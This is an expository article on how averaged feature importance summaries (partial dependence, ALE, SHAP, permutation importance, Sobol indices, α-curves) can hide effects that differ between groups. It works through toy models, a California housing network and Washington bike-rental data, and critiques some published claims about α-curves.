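# When average feature importance hides effects that differ between groups

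## What a global importance score averages over

Feature importance methods describe how much a predictive model depends on each of its inputs, called features. The model is a function $f$ fitted to data. It takes a row of measurements, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a number, such as a predicted risk of stroke. In a linear model without interactions, a feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction when the feature goes up by one unit, and it is the same for every patient. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no such coefficient. With these models, ten extra kilograms may raise the predicted risk a lot for one patient and not at all for another.

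Analysts who want an overview of a model usually compute a global importance score, which is one number per feature for the whole dataset, or draw an average effect curve, which shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) distinguish effect from importance in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*. An effect has a direction and a size, while importance is a looser notion of relevance that people measure in several ways. They also argue against condensing the effects of a non-linear model into a single number.

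*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for an averaged effect curve that represents many individual rows badly, and attributes it mostly to interactions. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A feature that interacts with no others contributes a separate term to the model, $f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_{-j}(x_{-j})$, so every row has the same curve for that feature, apart from a shift up or down. When a feature does interact with others, its curve can have different shapes in different rows, and averaging can hide those differences.

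### The common summaries

Let $x_j$ stand for the feature of interest, $x_{-j}$ for all the other features, $Y$ for the outcome the model predicts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data.

The local sensitivity $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the slope of the model's output at one data point when only $x_j$ moves. Its plain average is the mean derivative. Positive and negative slopes offset each other in that average, so researchers in sensitivity analysis (the study of how a system's output varies with its inputs) also use absolute and squared slopes. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, set out the versions side by side:

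$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right], \qquad \mu_j^* = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right|, \qquad \nu_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

The square root of $\nu_j$ is the root mean square slope. Tree models are step functions, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. For these models, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend using the change in prediction over a finite step instead.

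Permutation importance works by sabotage. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again and records how much the error rises. With $\tilde{x}_j$ for the shuffled column and $L$ for a loss such as squared error, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$PI_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(\tilde{x}_j, x_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(x))].$$

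Some authors use the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference. Shuffling a feature breaks its association with the outcome, but *xplainfi* (2026) points out that it also breaks the feature's associations with all the other features.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces attributions: it divides a single prediction among the features. Start from the average prediction, reveal the row's feature values one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves when $x_j$ appears. The answer depends on which features came before, so SHAP averages over all orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the features in the set $S$, and there are $p$ features,

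$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, $\phi_j$ is the coefficient times the difference between $x_j$ and its mean. The usual global score is the mean of $|\phi_j|$ over the rows. To define $v$, one can fill in the unknown features from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two choices agree only when the features are independent.

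Partial dependence is the commonest average effect curve. For each value of $x_j$, the analyst writes that value into every row, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

$$PD_j(x_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Without averaging, each row $i$ has its own curve, $f(x_j, x_{-j}^{(i)})$. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. The partial dependence curve is the mean of the ICE curves.

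Writing the same value into every row can produce rows that could never occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives an example with 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_1 = x_2$. Partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.3$ needs predictions for the whole range of $x_2$, most of it far from any data, where a flexible model may return almost anything. His alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages slopes only over rows that really have a value near $z$, and then adds these averages up along the axis:

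$$ALE_j(x_j) = \int_{z_0}^{x_j} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\, x_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant}.$$

In practice, one divides the axis into intervals and, for each row, takes the difference between the predictions at the two ends of its interval. This also works for trees.

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the model's output. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives both of the usual ones, here with the model's output in place of the response:

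$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The first-order index $S_j$ is the expected share of the variance removed by fixing $x_j$ alone. The total index $T_j$ is the expected share that remains after fixing every feature except $x_j$. If the features are independent, $T_j - S_j$ is the share that $x_j$ contributes through interactions.

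When features are independent, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j]$ is the partial dependence curve, so $S_j$ is the variance of that curve divided by the variance of the model's output, which is how Vannucci estimates it. Under independence, permutation importance with squared error is also $2\,T_j\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$, a result that Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) recount in *MDA for random forests*. When features depend on one another, the same paper finds an additional term in permutation importance that grows with the dependence. It also finds that popular random forest packages compute three different versions of the score, which converge to different quantities.

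### Opposite slopes that cancel

Suppose a model predicts $f = s \cdot x$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $s$. The prediction rises one for one with $x$ in half the rows and falls at the same rate in the other half.

Partial dependence at any value of $x$ is the average of $x$ and $-x$, which is 0, so the curve is flat. ALE is flat too, because the average slope is 0 everywhere. The first-order Sobol index is also 0, because it is the variance of a flat curve. But $x$ determines the prediction exactly once $s$ is known, and the total Sobol index is 1. Permutation importance is 2, twice the variance of the model's predictions, because shuffling replaces $x$ with an unrelated value $x'$ and the squared change in the prediction averages $\mathbb{E}[(x - x')^2] = 2$.

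SHAP gives an intermediate result. Revealing $x$ changes the expected prediction only if $s$ is already known, which happens in half of the orders. SHAP therefore attributes $s \cdot x/2$ to $x$ and the other half to $s$, the variable that switches the sign of $x$'s effect. For a standard normal $x$, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.40.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated nearly this case and trained boosted trees on it. In their 1,000 rows, the slope of the outcome on $X_2$ was $-5$ when a third variable was negative and $+5$ otherwise. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ suggested no meaningful relation, although a scatterplot of the data showed one. The ICE curves separated into a rising set and a falling set.

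Their example from real data is messier. In a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston census tracts, the partial dependence curve for the average age of the homes is largely flat, perhaps falling slightly. When they shifted the ICE curves to start from the same point at the lowest age, the curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the observed price range. Predicted prices mostly rose with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and fell with age in the others. Below an age of about 60, predictions hardly changed in any tract. The effects therefore cancel only partly, and only over part of the age range, which is probably closer to what an analyst should expect than a clean cross.

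### A steep slope in a few cases

Now suppose the slope on $x$ is 10 in 5% of the rows and 0 in the rest. The mean slope is 0.5, the root mean square slope is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 100} \approx 2.24$, and the maximum is 10. The mean is small because most of the slopes are 0. None are negative, so taking absolute values changes nothing.

The choice of importance measure can change which feature ranks first. Suppose we add a second feature $z$ with a slope of 1 in every row, so that $f = 10\,g\,x + z$, where $g$ is 1 in the 5% and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that $x$ and $z$ are standard normal and that $x$, $z$ and $g$ are independent. Then $z$ ranks above $x$ by mean absolute slope (1 to 0.5) and by mean absolute SHAP value (0.80 to 0.40). But $x$ ranks above $z$ by permutation importance with squared error (10 to 2), because squaring gives large effects more weight.

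Mean slope ranks $x$ below $z$ once the steep group is smaller than 10% of the rows, and squaring the slopes before averaging only lowers that threshold to 1%. If the group is one in two hundred rows, both measures rank $x$ below $z$, even though the model responds to $x$ ten times as strongly as to $z$ for everyone in the group. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) generalises the squaring with α-curves, which show how the average slope changes as higher powers give the steepest rows more weight.

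*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the same problem in a model of mortality risk. A single importance score combines the size of an effect with how common it is, so a feature with a low score can still have a very large effect on the predicted risk for a few people. The paper's remedy is to plot every row's SHAP value as a point, so that rare large effects appear as long tails.

A small mean squared slope $\nu_j$ guarantees that a feature contributes little to the variance of the output. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kucherenko and Iooss bound the feature's share of that variance by $T_j \le \nu_j / (\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f))$. But the variance is taken over the whole dataset, and a few percent of the patients can contribute little to it even if they are the patients who matter.

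### Two curves that average to a straight line

In the third toy model, half the rows follow $x + x^2$ and the other half $x - x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The squares cancel, so the average is the straight line $x$. Partial dependence and ALE both give exactly that line, although neither group follows it. Between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, the line rises by 0.5, while the prediction rises by 1.25 in the first group and falls by 0.25 in the second.

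This failure is easier to miss than a flat curve because the feature has a high importance and a plausible, simple effect. The first-order index is 0.63 and the total index is 0.79. The gap of 0.17 (computed before rounding) shows that some interaction exists, but not that the straight line is an artefact of it.

The table collects the values for $x$ in all three models. In the middle column, the number after "vs" belongs to $z$.

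| Summary | $s \cdot x$ | Slope 10 in 5% of rows | $x \pm x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean derivative | 0 | 0.5 vs 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 0.5 vs 1 | 1.25 |
| Root mean square derivative | 1 | 2.24 vs 1 | 1.53 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.40 | 0.40 vs 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 2 | 10 vs 2 | 0.84 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0.04 vs 0.17 | 0.63 |
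| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.83 vs 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Partial dependence and ALE | flat | slope 0.5 vs 1 | straight line |

Cancellation affects every summary that averages effects before measuring their size. This includes the first-order Sobol index, which is never negative but squares a curve that averaging may already have flattened. Scores that take absolute values or squares row by row avoid cancellation, but they still dilute effects confined to a small group, and absolute values do so sooner than squares. False linearity affects only curves. A single number has no shape to distort, so it also has no shape that could alert a reader to a problem.

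ICE curves aren't averaged, so they show all three patterns, although fifty steep lines among a thousand are easy to overlook. *RHALE* (2023) raises the same concern about ALE, which also needs a measure of how much individual slopes differ from their average. Another option is to split the rows into regions with similar curves and plot one average for each, as MCML's *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026) explains for a general reader.

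Breaking an average importance score down by row can suggest group differences that don't exist. Wagner, in *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance*, splits the permutation score into each row's contribution and tests this on simulated data with purely additive effects and no interactions, $y = 5x_1 + 5x_2 + x_3$ plus noise. The contributions for $x_2$ still vary widely. Rows with extreme values get large contributions because shuffling moves an extreme value further on average than a middling one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that even when a fitted model does contain different curves for different patients, the differences may come from noise, overfitting or sparse data.

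### The model, the data and the cause

All of these summaries describe the function $f$, but readers often want to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome in the data, or how changing the feature would affect the outcome.

How important a feature is to a model depends on the attribution method, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

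Inferring from a feature's importance that it is associated with the outcome is a further step, and Ewald and colleagues show with small examples how it can go wrong. Let $Y$ and $x_1$ be independent, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, and let the model be $f = x_1 - x_2$. On the original data, the model always predicts 0. When $x_1$ is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel, the squared error rises from 1 to 3, and $x_1$ gets a permutation importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to $Y$. A linear model that they trained on simulated data contained a similar term, $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, for two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome.

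In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but a perfect model relies on both. This is the cancelling model $s \cdot x$ in binary form, and it shows that a feature can be important to the model without being associated with the outcome, even when the features are independent and the model is right. Conversely, a feature that changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean is associated with the outcome, yet the best possible model under squared error ignores it, so its permutation importance is 0.

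An importance score also depends on which model is fitted. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, observe that many models may fit a dataset about equally well while relying on different features. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. An importance score from one fitted model is a single point in that range.

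Causal conclusions require more than an accurate description of the model. Suppose a model predicts strokes from medical records that include whether each patient takes a blood pressure drug. Doctors prescribe the drug to people at high risk. If the records do not fully capture that risk, the model may predict strokes with higher probability for patients on the drug, and its partial dependence curve will rise. The curve correctly describes the model, but using it to decide whether to take the drug could do harm.

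*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats Zhao and Hastie's result that a partial dependence curve estimates the causal effect of a feature on the outcome if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none of them may be a consequence of the feature. Checking this requires knowledge about the world that no importance method supplies.

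*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) notes that partial dependence shows only a feature's direct effect on the model's output, with all other features held at the values they had before the change. If exercise lowers weight and lower weight reduces the predicted risk, the partial dependence curve for exercise omits the reduction due to weight loss. Someone deciding whether to exercise would want that reduction included.

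A model's slope can also differ between groups even when the treatment effect is the same. Suppose the stroke model has a steep slope on the drug among patients over 70 and a flat one among younger patients. The drug may work differently with age, or doctors may treat older patients only when they are already very ill, in which case the steep slope reflects who gets the prescription. A treatment effect is the change that the treatment causes in a person's own outcome. The surest way to learn whether it differs between old and young patients is to assign the drug at random in both groups and compare the results.

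## Measuring steep regions in a cube-root function and California house prices

Averaging slopes and averaging their squares can rank different features first, as happened with the feature whose slope was 10 in 5% of the rows. The slopes can be raised to other powers too. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues compute the average for a range of powers and plot the results as one curve per feature, called the α-curve. A feature that matters a lot in a small region should have a curve that starts low and ends high.

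### How to read an α-curve

Take the model's local sensitivity to $x_j$ at each of the $N$ data points, drop the signs, and compute the generalised mean of power α:

$$M_\alpha(j) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At α = 1 this is the mean absolute slope. At α = 2 it is the root mean square slope, called the mean squared sensitivity in the paper. As α grows, the steepest rows get more weight, and in the limit only the largest slope in the dataset remains. In the paper's plots, α runs from 1 to 16, and the maximum appears on the right after a break in the axis. The features need a common scale, since a slope per kilometre is a thousand times a slope per metre.

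Each power corresponds to a different way of disturbing the data. If $x_j$ can be nudged by up to the same small amount in every row, the largest possible total change in the predictions is proportional to the mean absolute slope. If only the combined size of the nudges is limited, the largest change comes from nudging the steepest row alone, and it is proportional to the maximum absolute slope. The paper proves that other ways of measuring the nudges and the response lead to the powers in between, provided the model is twice continuously differentiable.

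An α-curve never falls. Write $s_i$ for the absolute slopes and take a power β larger than α. Raising numbers to the power β/α is a convex operation, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^{\beta} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^{\alpha}\right)^{\beta/\alpha},$$

and taking the β-th root of both sides gives $M_\beta \ge M_\alpha$. The two are equal only if all the slopes have the same size.

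A flat curve therefore means that the slope has the same size $C$ in every row. If the slope varies continuously over a region that the data fill, it cannot jump from $C$ to $-C$, so it must be constant. The model then has the form $f = Cx_j + g(x_{-j})$, in which the effect of $x_j$ is linear and involves no interactions. The paper presents a flat curve as equivalent to this form, but the equivalence can fail when the data have gaps. In the cancelling model $s \cdot x$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the slope on $x$ has size 1 in every row, so the α-curve is flat at 1. A feature with no interactions can produce the same curve, although in the cancelling model the effect reverses between the two groups. The signed mean slope is 0 in the cancelling model and 1 in the additive one, so it is worth reporting next to the curve.

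A late rise is easiest to understand with a feature whose slope is $h$ in a fraction $p$ of the rows and 0 elsewhere. Its α-curve is $h\,p^{1/\alpha}$. With $h = 10$ and $p = 0.05$, the curve rises from 0.5 at α = 1 to 4.7 at α = 4 and 8.3 at α = 16. If only one row in 200 has this slope, neither of the usual averages ranks the feature above one with a slope of 1 everywhere. But the α-curve passes 1 at about α = 2.3 and reaches 7.2 at α = 16, revealing the steep rows that the averages hide.

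A high value at the right-hand end of the plot may come from a steep region or from a single data point. For example, in a dataset of 50,000 rows, one row with a slope of 10 and 49,999 with a slope of 0 give a height of about 5 at α = 16.

### A cube root that is steep at zero

The authors first try the method on a function they know exactly:

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + 0.1\sqrt[3]{X_3}.$$

They drew 50,000 samples from standard normal distributions and included several extra inputs that the formula does not use. They calculated the slopes and SHAP values from the formula instead of training a network, so fitting error does not affect the comparison.

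The table gives the main summaries, derived from the formula, for the three inputs that matter. The starred values vary between samples and are typical for 50,000 rows.

| Summary | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope (α = 1) | 1.60 | 2 | 0.083 |
| Root mean square slope (α = 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.4* |
| Maximum slope | 9* | 2 | 50* |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.97 | 1.60 | 0.086 |
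| Permutation importance (squared error) | 4 | 8 | 0.016 |
| Total Sobol index | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.13% |

SHAP, permutation importance and the root mean square slope all score $X_3$ far below the other two variables. The α-curve for $X_3$ also starts near zero, but it climbs rapidly beyond α = 4 and ends far above the others. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that the other methods missed a region where changes to $X_3$ cause large changes in $Y$, and where $Y$ is much more sensitive to $X_3$ than to $X_2$. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023), uses the same example and says that $X_3$ should stay in the model even though the averaged sensitivities suggest removing it.

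The steep region is tiny. The slope on $X_3$ is $\frac{1}{30}|X_3|^{-2/3}$, which exceeds the slope of 2 on $X_2$ only when $X_3$ is within about 0.002 of zero, as it is for roughly 86 of the 50,000 samples. Moving $X_3$ across this interval changes $Y$ by 0.026, while the standard deviation of $Y$ is 2.45. Going from $X_3 = -1$ to $X_3 = 1$ changes $Y$ by 0.2, and the same move in $X_2$ changes it by 4. If either input changes by the same amount, and that amount is larger than about 0.022, $X_2$ has the bigger effect on $Y$, wherever $X_3$ starts. So the claim about large changes in $Y$ does not hold, because the slope on $X_3$ is steep only over a distance too short to change $Y$ much.

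The variance gives the same answer. $X_1^2$ contributes 2, $2X_2$ contributes 4 and the cube-root term contributes 0.008, or about 0.13% of the 6.008 total. Dropping $X_3$ and keeping the rest of the formula would cause errors of about 0.09 on an output that varies by several units. The low rankings correctly reflect how much of the variation in $Y$ comes from $X_3$, which is usually what matters when deciding which inputs to keep. Pizarroso Gonzalo's advice makes sense only for someone who needs $Y$ almost exactly.

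In the earlier toy model, by contrast, the slope was 10 over the whole range of $x$ for everyone in the steep group, and the feature accounted for 83% of the variance. Both features have α-curves that start low and end high, so telling them apart requires checking how far the output moves when the feature changes by a realistic amount, for instance with ICE curves.

### A maximum that grows with the sample

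The cube root is also an odd choice of test function for this method. The paper's theorem requires a twice continuously differentiable function, but the cube root is not even differentiable at zero, where its slope is infinite. The computation still produces finite numbers because no sample falls exactly on zero.

For a normal $X_3$, the average of $|X_3|^{-2\alpha/3}$ is infinite when α is 1.5 or more, so there is no finite population α-mean to estimate. This range includes the root mean square slope (α = 2), a standard importance measure. In this range, the height of the curve depends on how close the nearest sample is to zero.

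The typical maximum slope grows with the sample size to the power two thirds. With 500 samples it would be about 2.3, barely above the slope on $X_2$. With 50,000 it is about 50, and with 5 million it would be over 1,000. Analysts with 500 and 5 million rows would draw very different conclusions about $X_3$ from the same function, even though $X_3$'s share of the variance would be 0.13% in both cases. A trained network would smooth out the cube root near zero, so its maximum slope would be finite but would depend on how closely the network fitted the function.

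Steepness and share of variance can differ even without such a singularity. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same root mean square slope, yet $X_2$ contributes twice as much variance because $2X_2$ always rises, whereas $X_1^2$ falls until $X_1$ reaches zero and then rises. Above α = 2, $X_1$ ranks above $X_2$ in steepness.

Kucherenko and Iooss also give a version of their bound for normal inputs. If the inputs are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma_j$,

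$$T_j \le \frac{\sigma_j^2\,\nu_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $\nu_j$ is the mean squared slope and $T_j$ the total Sobol index. The bound is exact for $X_2$ and twice the true value for $X_1$. For $X_3$ it is infinite, so it says nothing. A large mean squared slope therefore does not imply a large share of the variance. They add that the two rankings tend to agree for linear and nearly linear models and can be very different for highly non-linear ones, which are the models for which people want α-curves.

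### Four rankings of the same housing model

The paper also covers two real datasets, one of voice recordings from Parkinson's patients and one of California house prices. The housing data come from the 1990 US census. Each row is a block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and the outcome is its median house value. The features are median income, median house age, population, latitude, longitude, and the average numbers of rooms, bedrooms and people per household.

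The researchers trained a neural network with one hidden layer of five sigmoid neurons for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. They chose the settings by ten-fold cross-validation. According to the 2023 preprint of the paper, they standardised the features and rescaled the house values to lie between 0 and 1, so a slope gives the change in rescaled price per standard deviation of the feature.

They then ranked the features in four ways. SHAP was too slow for the full dataset, so they ran it on 1,000 random block groups. In their timing tests, SHAP became infeasible beyond 20 features. α-curves are faster because they need little more computation than running the model on the data.

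| Method | Most important features | Latitude and longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square slope | Longitude and latitude, then income and household size | At the top |
| α-curves | Location; latitude has the largest maximum slope | At the top |
| SHAP (1,000 rows) | Bedrooms, then household size | Barely important |
| Permutation importance | Rooms and household size | At the bottom, with negative scores |

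The small SHAP sample is unlikely to explain the conflict. An average over 1,000 random rows has a standard error of about 3% of the standard deviation between rows, far too little to move location from the top of the ranking to nearly the bottom.

The strangest result is the negative permutation scores, which mean that shuffling latitude or longitude made the network's predictions more accurate. The paper calls this counterintuitive and suggests that it may come from the way the variables were permuted. Shuffling one coordinate does put some block groups in the Pacific or in Nevada, but if the network had learned how location affects prices, these impossible locations should have made its errors larger.

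Permutation importance can be negative when a model gets the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the outcome is $Y = x$, with $x$ standard normal, and the model predicts $-x$. Its mean squared error is 4. Shuffling $x$ makes the predictions unrelated to the outcome and the error falls to 2, so the permutation importance is $-2$. The slope is $-1$ in every row, so the α-curve is flat at 1 and doesn't show that the effect is reversed. The housing model may similarly have responded strongly to location in a way that made its predictions worse. A mistake in the calculation could also be responsible, such as passing data to the permutation software on a different scale from the training data. The paper doesn't report the housing network's prediction error, which would have been the first thing to check.

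### Checking an explanation against a map

To decide between the rankings, Pizarroso and colleagues plot the actual median house values on a map of California. The highest prices are near the coast, around San Francisco and Los Angeles. They say this supports the α-curves and contradicts SHAP. In the preprint, they wrote more mildly that the map "makes us doubt" the SHAP explanation.

The map would look the same if the network ignored latitude and longitude. It shows that location is associated with price in the data, while SHAP and α-curves describe what the network does with its inputs. When introducing the method, the paper warns that α-curves describe the chosen model and not the data that produced it. A network could predict high prices near the coast from income and household size without using the coordinates much. For such a network, SHAP would be right to assign the coordinates low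 importance, and the map would not be evidence against that result.

The map could still raise doubts about the network. If location matters for prices but the network barely uses it, the network may be poor, or other features may carry the same information. Comparing its test error with that of a network trained without coordinates would help to show which is true. To check the explanation, one could give inland block groups coastal coordinates, without changing their other features, and see how much the predictions change.

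The paper also suggests that latitude has a high maximum slope because a small step in latitude might separate two blocks with very different prices, such as the first and second rows of houses from the beach. A network with five hidden neurons has to describe the whole state with five sigmoid ramps, so it seems unlikely to distinguish between neighbouring rows of houses. The α-curve does not show where the block groups with steep slopes are. A map of the slopes would have shown this, but the paper's map shows prices. The paper also suggests that house age might influence prices as much as house size does, but this rests on the two features having similar maximum slopes, each of which comes from one block group.

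### Slopes along directions the data do not take

California runs from north-west to south-east, so places further north also tend to be further west. The slope with respect to latitude describes a move due north, which along much of the coast is also a move inland. The slope therefore mixes the effect of being further north with the effect of being further from the sea.

The correlation also makes the slopes larger. Suppose standardised latitude $a$ and longitude $b$ have a correlation of $-0.9$, and that prices depend only on the distance from the coast, which is roughly proportional to $a + b$. This sum varies much less than either coordinate, because a high $a$ usually comes with a low $b$. For the predictions to have a variance of 1, the model has to be

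$$f = -2.24\,(a + b).$$

Both slopes have size 2.24, while a single independent feature would need a slope of only size 1 to produce the same variance. A model can therefore have steep slopes in latitude and longitude partly because the two features are correlated. Few pairs of real block groups differ by a full standard deviation in latitude but have the same longitude.

The two versions of SHAP differ widely here. The mean absolute attribution of latitude is 1.78 when the unknown coordinate is averaged over its overall distribution, and 0.44 when it is averaged over its distribution given the known coordinate. Permutation importance becomes very large. With $f$ as both the model and the outcome, shuffling latitude produces a mean squared error of 10, ten times the variance of the predictions. This makes it even harder to explain the negative scores in the housing model by the permutation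 of correlated features.

Shares of variance are also hard to interpret when inputs are dependent. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) discusses a method that turns dependent inputs into uncorrelated ones, one after another, and notes that the results can depend strongly on the order. In the example, whichever coordinate comes first gets 5% of the variance and the other gets 95%. It makes more sense to treat location as one feature with two coordinates and ask how predictions change between real places.

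### Interactions, curvature and noise

The paper acknowledges that the method currently works only for models with a single numerical output and usable derivatives, which leaves out classification and tree models. Very large slopes or outliers can also distort the upper end of a curve. According to the paper, this should be a marginal problem that mostly affects very high values of α, but in its own cube-root example the averages are already unstable at α = 2. Noise is a related concern. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) compares several sensitivity measures on noisy functions and finds that derivative-based ones identify the influential inputs less reliably than the alternative it proposes.

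The limitation that matters most for finding groups is that a rising curve may come from an interaction or from a non-linear effect of the feature alone. Take two inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and compare

$$f = (x_1 + 2)(x_2 + 2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + 2x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + 2x_2.$$

The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $x_2 + 2$, and the slope of $g$ in $x_1$ is $x_1 + 2$. Both slopes are spread evenly between 1 and 3, so the two functions have the same α-curves, rising from 2 to 3. But only $f$ contains groups with different effects at the same value of $x_1$, and the slopes of two such rows can differ threefold.

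Pizarroso Gonzalo trained networks on noisy data from this product and from a second function that adds $x_1^2$ to it. To complement the α-curves, he used a measure called the interaction invariant, which was 1.03 for the product and 16.02 for the second function. The measure is designed to ignore interactions that disappear when the variables are transformed, as the product's does when taking logarithms turns it into a sum. This is useful when the choice of scale is arbitrary, but the product's low score is misleading if we want to know whether some people's predictions rise faster than others' in the original units. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, which he also considers, measures this more directly. It is 1 everywhere for $f$ and 0 everywhere for $g$.

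## Splitting hourly bike rentals into groups with similar effects

An α-curve can show that a model responds steeply to a feature somewhere, but not in which rows. Regional effect methods look for those rows by splitting the data into regions and drawing an average effect curve for each. Researchers often demonstrate them on hourly rentals from Capital Bikeshare, a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C. Each of the dataset's 17,379 rows covers one hour in 2011 or 2012 and includes the time, season, weather and whether it was a working day.

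In *Fast and Accurate Regional Effect Plots for Automated Tabular Data Analysis*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on these data to choose the best time for a promotional offer. The average curve for the hour of day peaks at about 8:30 am and 5 pm, with a dip in between. Working days follow that pattern because people ride to work and back. On days off, predicted rentals rise from 9 am, peak at noon and fall after 4 pm. Working days are about twice as common as days off, so they mostly determine the shape of the average curve. An operator who relied on that curve would schedule a weekend offer for the wrong time of day.

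### How GADGET chooses a split

Herbinger and colleagues developed a method that finds such regions automatically. They call it GADGET, for generalized additive decomposition of global effects. The analyst lists the features whose effects need explaining and the features that may define the regions. The two lists can be the same. With partial dependence, the method has five steps:

1. Compute each row's ICE curve for the feature of interest.
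2. Centre each curve by subtracting its own mean.
3. At each value of the feature, take the squared distance between every centred curve and the region's average centred curve, and add up all these distances.
4. Try every possible split, such as working day or day off, and choose the one that leaves the smallest total in the two new regions, summed over all the features of interest.
5. Repeat inside each new region until a stopping rule applies.

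With $h_i$ for the centred curve of row $i$, $\bar h_A$ for the average centred curve in region $A$, and $v_k$ for the values at which we evaluate the curves, the total in step 3 is

$$R_j(A) = \sum_k \sum_{i \in A} \bigl(h_i(v_k) - \bar h_A(v_k)\bigr)^2.$$

Centring matters because ICE curves can differ in height without differing in shape. Take four invented days and three hours:

| Day | 8 am | 1 pm | 5 pm | Mean | Centred curve |
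|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day, warm | 400 | 250 | 400 | 350 | +50, −100, +50 |
| Working day, cold | 300 | 150 | 300 | 250 | +50, −100, +50 |
| Day off, warm | 150 | 450 | 300 | 300 | −150, +150, 0 |
| Day off, cold | 50 | 350 | 200 | 200 | −150, +150, 0 |

Warm days have 100 more rentals than cold ones at every hour, so temperature does not interact with the hour. The average centred curve is −50, +25, +25, and the squared distances from it add up to 105,000. Splitting by working day reduces this total to 0, because the two centred curves in each region are identical, but it stays at 105,000 after a split by temperature, because each region contains one curve of each shape.

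Without centring, the total would be 142,500, and splitting by temperature would reduce it to 112,500 even though temperature does not change the effect of the hour. If warm days had 200 extra rentals instead of 100, temperature would replace working day as the first split.

The same reasoning holds for any model. A prediction has three parts: one that depends only on the hour, one that depends only on the other features, and one that depends on both. Subtracting each curve's mean removes the part that depends only on the other features, and subtracting the region's average curve then removes the part that depends only on the hour. Any remaining spread must come from interactions. The ALE version of GADGET uses slopes, which need no centring because terms without the hour don't change with the hour. SHAP values for the hour also exclude those terms.

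If the analyst lets GADGET split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest, enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity. That could take many regions, so Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth of three to six levels. They also stop splitting when a split reduces heterogeneity by less than a set fraction, usually 10% to 25%, of the previous split's reduction.

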